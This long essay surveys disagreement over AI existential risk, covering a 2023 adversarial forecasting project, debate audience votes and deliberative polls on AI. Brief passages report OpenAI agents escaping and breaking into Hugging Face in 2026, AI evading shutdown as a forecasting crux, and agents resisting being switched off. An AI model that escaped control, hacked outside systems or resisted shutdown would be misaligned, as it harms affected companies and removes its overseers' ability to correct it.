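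The researchers think the deepest differences concern what counts as good evidence. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For sceptics it was that humanity would soon die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while for worried participants it was that humanity would remain safe alongside something much cleverer. Sceptics also gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes, and worried participants gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps.

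One reader of the summary suggested that worried people have to rely on long arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong even so, and that one which fails to persuade a group of good forecasters is probably not good enough. This is a fair challenge to the worried side, but it is weaker now than when the project ended, because progress in AI has since surprised the superforecasters more than the experts.

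The project only slightly supports the podcast study's finding that disputes about AI risk rarely stem from differences in values. Its participants were estimating a probability, so they had little opportunity to disagree about what matters or how much risk is acceptable.

### Selection, sample size and the missing control group

The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly and seemed pleasant to work with. They did not invite people in the middle, whose views might have been easier to change. The results are weak evidence of how the public, or even most AI researchers, would respond to eight weeks of argument.

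Each side had only 11 people, so one or two could shift a median. The researchers could not reliably rank many of the 37 candidate questions against each other, though the results for the best few were robust. Forecasts made in ten minutes could also change considerably with more thought. The worried group's median forecast was at first a 37% risk of existential catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After an hour's thought it was 17%, which was lower than the group's forecast if those events never happened.

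The study also had no control group, so nobody can say how much of the fall in the worried group's forecast, from 25% to 20%, would have happened anyway in the spring of 2023. Half of those who changed their forecasts cited the news. The organisers could have asked similar people for two forecasts eight weeks apart, with no discussion in between. Another group could have read the same material alone, to show whether talking to opponents adds anything.

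Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects report more changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Scientists rarely gave up their original theory, but often each side had learned when its own theory held and when the other's did. These findings rely on the scientists' own recollections, and they may remember themselves too favourably.

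Scientists on opposite sides of a dispute have an advantage over the parties to the AI dispute, because they can often run an experiment. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help opposing scientists in a dispute about how much members of minority groups stand out. Tetlock worked on both this study and the 2023 project. AI could perhaps also help the parties to the AI dispute find better questions. But it can't show them what will happen by 2100, and sceptics and worried people might not trust the same AI.

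### The cruxes in December 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute says most of the 2023 questions stay open until 2030, so comparing their wording with events so far gives only provisional results.

| By 2030 | Chance in 2023: worried / sceptics | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | AI agents have escaped and broken into other systems, which is not enough to show all three abilities |
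| Developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | Arguably half met |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% / 2% | AI does a growing share of AI research, but under human direction |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | Apparently met |
| The US government requires tests before AI is deployed | 80% / 10% | Not met; the White House accord is voluntary |
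| International agreements halt AI development for at least six months | 5% / 3% | Not met |

The escape of OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, comes closest to meeting the conditions of the question about disabling an AI. The question's list of power-seeking behaviour includes autonomous hacking by an AI. OpenAI then paused part of its work, but this is not clearly an attempt to disable or destroy the system responsible. If a judge did count it, the median answers from 2023 imply that worried participants would raise their estimate to 30% and sceptics would double theirs to 0.2%. The gap in percentage points would then be wider than when the project began.

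The incident is weaker evidence on the best crux. An agent that breaks into another company's computers has not necessarily copied itself there, paid for its own operation or resisted being switched off, and the crux is whether a tester will conclude that AI can do all three. People may also dispute that conclusion. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the detailed criteria confusing and thought one was much harder than the rest and would take a team of human engineers. During the project, a sceptic called James objected that the answer to whether AI has these abilities might be "Yes, but only barely".

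Rapid AI progress can surprise both sides without changing how much they disagree. AI proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026, so the question it has most clearly met is whether it would solve new mathematical problems. Hardly anybody had thought that question important. In 2023, the median sceptic expected to learn nothing about existential risk from such a result. The median worried participant expected to learn very little, and would have become slightly *less* worried.

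Participants predicted these changes in themselves, and the project gave one reason to doubt such predictions. Worried participants often said that particular new policies would barely affect their forecasts, but within weeks three of them had lowered their forecasts because policymakers were taking AI seriously. The institute's 2025 follow-up compared forecasts from the tournament with events, which doesn't show whether people updated as they had said they would. Researchers would have to ask the same 22 people for their forecasts again to find out, ideally before reminding them what they had predicted.

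## Whether staged debates change what audiences think about AI risk

The forecasters spent weeks examining each other's arguments and barely changed their minds. A public debate lasts an hour or two, and the speakers mostly try to persuade the audience rather than each other. Organisers sometimes ask the audience the same question before and after the debate, which gives a rough measure of whether the speakers persuaded anyone.

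### A Harvard audience hears the case for doom

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the danger of superintelligence. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began with a 13-minute talk arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from academics and AI safety researchers. One counterargument was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

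*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys of attendees from before and after the event. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if nobody did much to restrain AI companies. The two surveys could be matched for 89 people.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
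| Median estimate of the risk | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| "Very" or "completely" confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

Kestin and Soares describe the median as rising from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, so the median could only stay in the same range or jump to another. The mean rose by six points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

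| How much they had heard about the topic | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing at all.)

None of the ten self-described experts became more worried. Most had presumably heard Soares's arguments before. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two of the ten lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that the event reassured experts.

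Before the event, newcomers and experts were about equally worried. Afterwards, people who had known less tended to be more worried. Those who had heard only a little also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 overall. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. But an hour with a persuasive author could make a newcomer more confident whether or not the author was right. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when some people may have decided they had known less than they thought.

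The study's biggest weakness is its lack of a control group. An hour spent thinking about extinction might raise people's estimates whoever was speaking, and some attendees may have felt they should give a higher figure after listening to Soares. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the results exaggerate the effect. Running the event again with a sceptic giving the opening talk would help, as would a deliberative poll, which adds balanced briefing and can include a control group.

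The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before anyone spoke was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Unlike the audience, though, the researchers weren't told to assume that companies would be unrestrained. Nearly everyone in the Harvard audience already agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Amodei and Lifland could both agree with that, so the survey doesn't show whether the event changed anyone's mind about a pause.

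### The Munk Debate of 2023

The best-known debate on AI risk took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila research institute argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it.

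| Speaker | Side | Might AI soon match or exceed people? | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | For | Yes, perhaps in 5 to 20 years | Nobody can rule out a catastrophe, so people should be cautious |
| Bengio | For | Yes, perhaps in 5 to 20 years | Recent progress was surprisingly fast, and people could misuse AI or lose control of it |
| LeCun | Against | Yes, perhaps in 5 to 20 years, but not with language models | Developers will keep AI under control |
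| Mitchell | Against | Not in the foreseeable future | The warnings are speculation and distract from present harms |

LeCun was closer to his opponents than to his partner, Mitchell, on when powerful AI would arrive. Mitchell expected LeCun's research programme to fail, along with every other attempt to build human-level AI. An audience member who voted against the motion might have agreed with LeCun that powerful AI was coming and would be safe, or with Mitchell that it wasn't coming.

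Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Tegmark and Bengio, listed five ways in which the two sides talked past each other. One was over whether to count future safety work when judging the threat. LeCun said there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to recognise the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires, which rarely spread through a modern city, largely because fire chiefs take the possibility very seriously. Two people who expected the same future could therefore vote differently on the motion, depending on whether they counted future safety work.

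The speakers also kept discussing when dangerous AI would arrive and whether it would be a language model, although the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes pointed out that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, everyone would call it an existential threat today.

All four speakers also drifted into policy. Byrnes thought the risk was very serious but weakly opposed a recent proposal to ban large training runs, so he would have voted for the motion without meaning to support a ban. Mitchell brought in priorities by arguing that even discussing existential risk was a dangerous distraction from misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that this assumes the risk is negligible, which was the point under debate. Both sides also made arguments that hinted at which camp was more respectable, and such hints are better at winning debates than at showing who is right.

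Byrnes then guessed at the cruxes of his disagreement with LeCun. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build human-level AI that obeys people, but Byrnes thinks the design would produce AI that doesn't care about them. If LeCun came to agree with Byrnes, he would probably also have to give up his argument that good AI will stop bad AI. The podcast study, however, treated that argument as a separate reason for LeCun's disagreement with Yampolskiy. LeCun may disagree with Byrnes and Yampolskiy for different reasons, but someone would have to ask him to find out.

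### What a vote before and after can measure

Before the Munk Debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. Reports of the final vote differ. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a swing of three points against the motion. *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* (2023), a blog post from the following week, reported a gain of four points for the opponents, and another account put the final vote at 61% to 39%, a swing of six. The voting system had apparently broken down, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. If different people answered, the swing might not reflect any change of mind.

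According to a short summary of an article from the news site The Hub, posted by Munk Debates (2023), the result meant that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. That doesn't follow, because a swing is only the difference between the numbers of people who moved each way. Here are three invented audiences of 1,000 people, each starting with 670 for the motion and 330 against.

| Audience | Switch to against | Switch to for | Final vote | Share who switched |
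|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 640–360 | 3% |
| B | 200 | 170 | 640–360 | 37% |
| C | 67 | 33 | 636–364 | 10% |

Audiences A and B give the same result, although twelve times as many people change sides in B. In audience C, each side persuades exactly a tenth of its opponents. Support for the motion still falls by 3.4 points, about the swing that Munk Debates reported, because the motion started with more supporters than opponents. The Munk result is therefore poor evidence that LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments.

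Large shifts in opposite directions do happen. *Winning a Debate* analyses 88 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared, which recorded how individual votes moved. In a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, about a quarter of the audience switched sides, but support for the motion fell by only one point. The side arguing for the motion won over 44% of the voters who had opposed it, lost 26% of its own, and won more of the undecided than the other side did. It still officially lost because it had started with 57% of the vote and its opponents with 25%, so it lost more voters to the other side than it gained from it.

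Popular positions often lose ground in this series. Six of the seven motions that began with at least 60% support lost. *Why Refuse To Debate*, by the economist Robin Hanson, found a similar pattern in 27 earlier debates and suggested that a position seems more plausible when it gets half of the time on stage. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* gives this some support. It reports an experiment in which people became less favourable to vaccination after watching a debate with a science denier, though the drop was smaller when an advocate rebutted the denier. But scientists disagree far more about AI risk than about vaccines, so it is harder to say which side of an AI debate is getting more time than it deserves.

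Open to Debate, as the series is now called, analyzed 119 of its debates and found that the winning side gained about 10 points on average, with a median gain of 15 points in debates on science and technology. The winner is by definition the side that gains more, so the average would be above zero even if opinions moved at random, and these figures may overstate how open audiences are to persuasion. Still, the Munk swing was small by comparison.

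Supporters of a motion can also vote tactically, opposing it in the first vote and supporting it in the second. In an audience of 1,000, thirty people doing this would produce a three-point swing without changing their minds.

Judging who won a debate is different from deciding what to believe. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) found that laughter and applause were related to the results of 108 Intelligence Squared debates, so some votes may have gone to the more entertaining side. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate debates between a language model and human experts. The raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won. Good arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have thought that whoever agreed with them had won.

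A vote also misses people who come to respect the other side without joining it. Robert Rosenkranz, who founded Open to Debate, says he often meets audience members who voted the same way twice but were surprised to find the opposing arguments intellectually respectable. Such respect is a step towards meta-consensus, and organisers could measure it by asking people whether a reasonable person could hold the opposite view.

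### More recent AI debates

In September 2026 two conservatives debated AI at an event in Dallas for the American right. Joe Allen, a former editor on Steve Bannon's podcast, argued against the technology companies, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, defended AI. Smith (2026) reported no formal motion or audience vote, so the verdict in the headline, *AI loses a Dallas debate*, is a journalist's impression.

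Both men appealed to a fear of outsiders. Allen called AI agents "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies, and Lonsdale suggested that Chinese "psyops" were behind complaints about AI. Neither seems to have doubted that AI would greatly change the country. Lonsdale compared it to railways and aeroplanes, and Allen complained that billionaires were making the decisions without consulting anyone.

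Much of Allen's case, as Smith reported it, was about schools, relationships and surveillance. Someone could agree with him on all three and still think talk of human extinction is absurd. Allen also wanted government to intervene, which is awkward for conservatives who share his anger at technology companies but want a smaller state.

In April 2026 Allen had taken part in an online debate, *Can AI Companies Be Trusted to Self-Regulate?* (2026), whose motion made this problem worse. The motion combined the claim that AI companies can't be trusted to manage themselves with the claim that government must therefore interfere. Anyone who distrusts both companies and governments would have to either vote against a premise they accept or vote for a policy they reject.

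The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco* describes a debate on whether truth will survive AI, a question that has little to do with catastrophe. At the start, 68% of the 900 people there thought it would. The pessimists won by persuading 23% of the audience to switch to their side, more than the optimists persuaded. Optimism would have fallen to 45% if those people had all been optimists and nobody had switched the other way, but it would have stayed near 68% if almost as many had. Most of the audience may therefore still have believed that truth would survive AI, even though the pessimists won.

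At a conference in June 2026, Shapira split the case for doom into three claims: superintelligence is coming soon, nobody will align the first systems, and even aligned systems would lead to a lethal outcome (*Will AI actually destroy humanity*, 2026). Challengers disputed one claim at a time, and the audience voted on when to bring in the next challenger. If the audience had also voted on each claim before and after the debate, Shapira could have seen at which claim listeners stopped agreeing and which of the three arguments changed their minds.

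*Anti-Debate* (Boeree, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball discussed whether government should regulate AI. They first debated in the usual way. Then each had to make the strongest case for the other's view and attack his own, before they looked for a solution together. A good test of this format would be whether each man accepted the other's account of his position, which an audience vote wouldn't show.

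### How long the effects last

The best evidence on lasting change comes from elections. In *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, Le Pennec and Pons (2019) studied 56 televised debates between candidates for president or prime minister in seven countries, using surveys that asked people before the election how they planned to vote and afterward how they had voted. If a debate helped people decide, those interviewed just after it should have been more likely to vote as they had planned than those interviewed just before it, even after accounting for people making up their minds as an election approaches.

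Le Pennec and Pons found no such effect, even among people who said they had watched. The share of people whose voting plans matched their eventual vote rose by 17 percentage points over the last two months of a campaign, and the average debate contributed at most half a point. An earlier laboratory experiment with 145 people had found that a debate strongly affected opinions of the candidates immediately afterward. Le Pennec and Pons found no effect on voting intentions one to three days later and concluded that the effects of debates fade quickly.

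But the laboratory experiment measured what people thought of the candidates, which may change more easily than a vote. Researchers interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How presidential debates influence voters* found that news coverage after a debate changed people's opinions of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton but not whom they planned to vote for. Similarly, an audience might leave an AI debate impressed by Bengio but no more worried about AI.

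Competitive debating may entrench the speakers' views. Economists who questioned contestants at tournaments in Munich and Rotterdam found that debaters became more convinced of the side the organisers had assigned them. Tegmark and LeCun chose their own sides, so they presumably had even less reason to doubt their positions.

Most people know less about AI risk than about presidential candidates, so a debate about it might influence them more. Le Pennec and Pons note that researchers have found substantial effects on voting in low-income democracies, where organisers showed debates on smartphones or at public gatherings. They suggest this may be because voters there had little other political information. The Harvard results fit this explanation, since people who had heard little about the topic changed their estimates most. But Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience only on the night. Asking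 the same people again a month later would show whether those 12 points lasted longer than the effects of an election debate.

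## What deliberative polls and citizens' panels on AI have found

Debate audiences choose to attend, and organisers rarely compare them with people who stayed at home. To try to avoid both problems, the organisers of a deliberative poll recruit a representative sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and ask for their opinions before and after. Researchers have held several of these polls on AI, mostly about chatbots and software that makes decisions about people, but apparently none about pausing AI development.

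### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first deliberative poll, in the United Kingdom, in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Fishkin wanted to improve on ordinary polls, where many people give an opinion on something they have hardly thought about. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe a recent example from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. The main steps are:

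1. The organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population and ask each person's opinion of a list of proposals.
2. They give everyone a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Outside advisers check it for balance and accuracy.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions for experts.
4. A panel of experts who disagree with each other answers the questions.
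5. Participants give their opinions of the same proposals again.

Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree. Each person answers the final questions alone, which gives some protection against pressure to conform. In a citizens' assembly or jury, a smaller panel usually meets for longer and writes joint recommendations.

The best deliberative polls also have a control group, whose members answer both sets of questions without taking part. Suppose support for compulsory audits of AI companies rises from 50% to 62% among participants. Support might have risen anyway if, say, an AI agent hacked a bank that week. If support rose from 51% to 56% in the control group, deliberation accounts for about seven of the 12 percentage points. The 2023 project with sceptical and worried forecasters had no control group.

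A control group is only useful if its members resemble the participants. People who give up a weekend to talk about AI may be more open to persuasion than people who won't. Organisers get the fairest comparison by recruiting only people willing to take part and then choosing at random who does. Even then, they can't tell whether the reading, the discussion or the experts made the difference without another group that only reads the briefing.

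### The national poll of October 2025

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked Americans about proposals from the Colorado Consumer AI Act of 2024. According to its report, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The act covered algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan, health care or insurance, as Birkeland (2026) reported in *AI policy group makes recommendations*. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator behind it, wanted consumers to be able to see such decisions and correct mistakes.

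Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing. They also discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of developers, who build the algorithms, and deployers, who use them. For instance, a landlord might reject a tenant because of a program's score. The developer may have trained the program on bad data, or the landlord may have used it for something it wasn't meant to do. Lawmakers have to decide who must check for each kind of mistake.

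The size of the groups limits what the poll can show. If about half of each national group supported a proposal afterwards, chance alone could easily produce a gap of nine percentage points between participants and controls. For the Colorado groups, the figure is 18 points. A ten-point effect would therefore be fairly convincing in the national sample but not in Colorado. (Comparing each person's answers before and after can make the estimates more precise, because people who supported a proposal beforehand usually still support it.)

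Differences between political parties are even harder to measure. If the national sample included 70 Democrats and 70 Republicans, the gap between them on any proposal would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points. There may also be less disagreement between the parties for deliberation to reduce on AI than on other subjects. An earlier Stanford poll on voting and elections found many shifts towards agreement between the parties, but those issues were already very divisive. In Anthropic's national survey, most people in both parties already wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI.

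The act covered predictive algorithms but not generative AI. Its supporters were worried about unfair decisions, and none of its main provisions concerned loss of control over AI. A participant could have supported every rule in it while considering superintelligence a fantasy.

### What companies and officials have asked the public

An earlier deliberative poll in Norway covered similar questions about government use of AI. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen and colleagues asked participants about using AI to decide where refugees should settle, to help unemployed people into work and to inform parole decisions. Participants were generally more supportive of using AI after learning about these cases, and the researchers could attribute the change to the event because they had a control group.

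Meta has paid for the largest exercises. In 2022 it worked with Stanford on a poll of more than 6,300 people in 32 countries about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. The next poll was about AI chatbots. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video in 166 small groups, with a separate control group in each country. They considered 38 proposals on questions including where chatbots should get their information, whether chatbots should use people's past conversations or seem human, and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them.

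Participants in Meta's forum thought better of AI afterwards, especially those who had known little about it, and the views of people who used AI and people who didn't moved closer together. Newcomers also changed most at the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they became more worried. They had heard the case for doom, whereas Meta's participants had discussed how to design chatbots. Learning about AI can move opinion in either direction, depending on what people learn.

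In October 2024 Meta and Stanford held another forum, with about 1,000 people in the control group, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. It covered AI agents, which act for their users as well as answering them. Participants discussed how agents should interact with people and how far they should offer personal help without being asked.

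More companies joined in November 2025. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* describes an Industry-Wide Forum on agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Its industry partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about using them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected users' privacy or needed approval before completing an action. They also thought an agent should ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing.

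The announcement gives no figures for how far opinions moved, so it is unclear whether people formed these views during the discussion or already held them. But the finding about approval shows what acceptance depends on. Someone who says "no agents in banking" and someone who says "agents in banking, if I approve each payment" may disagree less than a yes-or-no poll would suggest.

### Finding the statement that divides a group

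vTaiwan, a public consultation project in Taiwan, has tried to show participants exactly where they part. It often uses Polis, a website where people post short statements and vote on each other's. Software then groups people who voted alike. At a workshop on AI in December 2024, the organisers used a decision tree to show where the groups split.

A decision tree sorts people by asking one question at a time. Suppose 100 people fall into two groups of 50, one cautious about AI and one enthusiastic. Here is how they vote on two invented statements:

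| Statement | Cautious people who agree | Enthusiasts who agree | People a guess would place correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should need a licence to train the largest models | 45 | 10 | 85 |
| AI will greatly change society | 48 | 46 | 52 |

If you knew only how someone had voted on licences, you could guess their group correctly 85 times out of 100. The statement about society barely helps, because nearly everyone agrees with it. The software would therefore put licences at the top of the tree. Among the 55 people who want licences, it would then search for the statement that best separates the 45 cautious ones from the ten enthusiasts.

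This is much quicker than drawing an argument tree by hand, and the statements come from the participants themselves. But the statement at the top isn't necessarily a crux. People may oppose licences because they think AI is harmless, and changing their minds about licences would not change that belief. The tree shows which opinions go together, while the podcast researchers tried to work out which disagreements cause the others. However, organisers can show a tree to the people in the room and ask whether it describes their disagreement, which is harder to do with podcast guests.

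### The missing panel on a pause

None of the Stanford or Norwegian polls had loss of control as its main subject. The table shows the closest each seems to have come to discussing it.

| Poll | Closest question to loss of control |
|---|---|
| Norway | Whether officials should rely on algorithms in decisions such as parole |
| Meta, chatbots | Whether chatbots should seem human |
| Meta, agents | How much agents should do without being asked |
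| National poll | Who is legally responsible for an algorithm |
| Industry-Wide Forum | Whether an agent should need approval before it acts |

Requiring an AI agent to get approval before acting is a kind of human control, and it would matter in the incidents that worry safety researchers, such as an agent resisting being switched off. But participants in the Industry-Wide Forum were thinking about an agent that might buy the wrong thing.

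No deliberative poll, citizens' assembly or jury appears to have asked a representative sample whether to pause AI, whether anyone should build superintelligence, or what risk of extinction is acceptable. Some citizens' panels have considered AI in general. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens met in November 2025 and wrote 20 proposals. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes these proposals and a survey of 734 residents.

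Project Save the World held an "AI Risk Inquiry" that came closer to the subject but lacked a representative sample. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the group's members signed up for five weekly discussions starting in late October 2025 and promised to study beforehand. People who join a group called Project Save the World are presumably more worried than most, much like the audience at Harvard. The inquiry's recommendations included a global citizens' assembly chosen by lot, as Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) reports.

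Ordinary opinion polls have asked about a ban, and voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred safety standards to a ban. But these voters had not heard experts argue that standards would fail or that a ban would be impossible to enforce. A deliberative poll could show whether voters would still prefer standards after hearing both arguments.

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are best suited to questions about values and acceptable risk, and less suited to finding out why an AI system failed, which takes specialised knowledge. Xiyue adds that giving an assembly the details might be dangerous, and that emergencies often need a faster response than an assembly can give.

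Whether to support a pause depends partly on values and partly on forecasts. Forecasters who spent weeks on the chance of catastrophe barely changed their estimates, and 200 members of the public are unlikely to resolve the question over a weekend. They could instead say what they would want if the experts continue to disagree. For example, organisers could ask whether participants would support a three-year pause if the risk of catastrophe were 1%, 10% or 50%, and then repeat the question with different chances that China would cheat. The answers would separate people who oppose a pause because they think AI is safe from people who oppose it because they think it would fail.

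### Agreeing about the disagreement

Participants in a deliberative poll may leave with the same preferences they brought and still have achieved something. The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer made this argument in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). They thought a diverse society could rarely expect full agreement, but that its members might reach a meta-consensus, in which they agree about the disagreement itself. It has three parts:

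- people accept that the values on the other side are legitimate
- they accept that the other side's factual beliefs are credible, even if they don't share them
- they agree on which options are worth considering and how those options relate to each other.

Dario Amodei and Eli Lifland each take the other's worries about China and about alignment seriously, and they are choosing from much the same list of policies. Olle Häggström and Emily Bender lack this common ground. Bender rejects the idea that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent technology, so she doesn't regard Häggström's fear of it as credible. They would have to settle this disagreement before they could usefully discuss a treaty.

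Agreement on how the options relate can prevent a voting cycle. Suppose three people have to choose between no special rules for AI, mandatory standards and a pause.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Pause | Standards | No rules |
| Emil | Standards | No rules | Pause |
| Farah | No rules | Pause | Standards |

Farah likes standards least because only the biggest companies could afford to meet them, and would rather stop everyone than give those companies an advantage. If the three vote on two options at a time, a pause beats standards, standards beat no rules, and no rules beat a pause, each by two votes to one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. If they vote first between a pause and standards, and then between the winner and no rules, they end up with no rules.

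Suppose they then discuss the options and come to see them as points on a line from loosest to strictest, with standards in the middle. Farah still wants no rules but now ranks standards second and a pause last. Dana and Emil prefer standards to no rules, and Emil and Farah prefer standards to a pause, so standards win both votes. This removes the cycle, although all three have kept their first choice.

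Theorists call preferences like these "single-peaked". Each person has a favourite place on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line, an odd number of voters can't produce a cycle.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean looked for this effect in data from several deliberative polls. They calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fit on one line. With three options, a ranking fits unless the person puts the middle option last. In the example, each person ranks a different option last at first, so only two of the three rankings fit, no matter which option goes in the middle, but all three fit after the discussion.

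List and colleagues found that this share generally rose after deliberation. It rose more on subjects that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about which option was best did not generally rise.

AI policy may be a promising subject for deliberation, since most people have thought little about a pause. But Dan Hendrycks thinks the 2026 midterm elections showed that voters already feel strongly about AI, and if he is right, deliberation may have less effect. There may also be no cycle in majority preferences for deliberation to prevent, since standards beat both alternatives in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

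A meta-consensus isn't neutral, however, because the line people agree on can change which option wins. Suppose the three people had instead agreed to arrange the options by how much they help large AI companies. A pause would be at one end because it stops those companies, standards would be at the other because they keep out smaller rivals, and having no rules would be in the middle. Farah and Emil could keep their original rankings, while Dana would still want a pause but would now rank having no rules above standards. Having no rules would then beat both alternatives by two votes to one, even though all three people have the same first choices as before.

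A briefing that orders the policy options from loose to strict puts standards in the middle, which helps anyone who wants standards, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A briefing that ordered the options by their effect on large companies could help people who want no rules at all. Organisers of a poll on AI policy should therefore ask participants to describe the choice in their own words before reading anything, and check whether those who saw the options in a different order reach the same result.

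### Who pays, who writes the briefing and who listens

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects. *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, examines why each company did so, what it asked people to consider and what resulted. A company could influence such a project more easily by choosing a convenient question than by interfering with the results. Meta's forum, for example, asked how chatbots should behave. Someone who thinks Meta should stop developing more powerful AI would have found little to vote for in the published list of questions.

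Siu (2025), the associate director of Stanford's lab, replied to this kind of concern in *Let the Public Govern AI* by pointing out that a small group of people often decides behind closed doors how AI should behave. On this view, a forum that a company pays for is better than no forum. As outside reviewers, the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions also checked the Industry-Wide Forum's briefing for balance and accuracy.

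Having advisers check the arguments is a good defence against the charge that the briefings were biased, but it doesn't address the choice of question. Advisers can do a good job of checking the arguments about whether an agent should ask permission without anyone asking whether companies should build the agent. An independent funder could ask that, and so could a group of companies if they let outsiders set the agenda.

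Even a balanced briefing on AI risk would be controversial. Sceptics would say that giving extinction half the pages made a fringe idea look respectable, while people like Häggström would say that giving it two pages out of 50 hid the main danger. The organisers could test how much the split matters by giving each half of the sample, chosen at random, a different version. If opinions in both halves shifted the same way, critics would have less reason to object.

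Another criticism is that the effects may fade, as those of election debates seem to. The best evidence against this comes from a study by Fishkin and colleagues on subjects other than AI, which followed up more than 500 American voters who had deliberated on five national issues for a weekend in 2019. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) reports that participants still voted differently from a control group about a year later. The researchers think the weekend had made people more engaged with politics. Participants may not have kept their new opinion of each proposal, though, and AI changes faster than most subjects. Someone who decided in 2025 that agents were safe enough might reasonably have changed their mind after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

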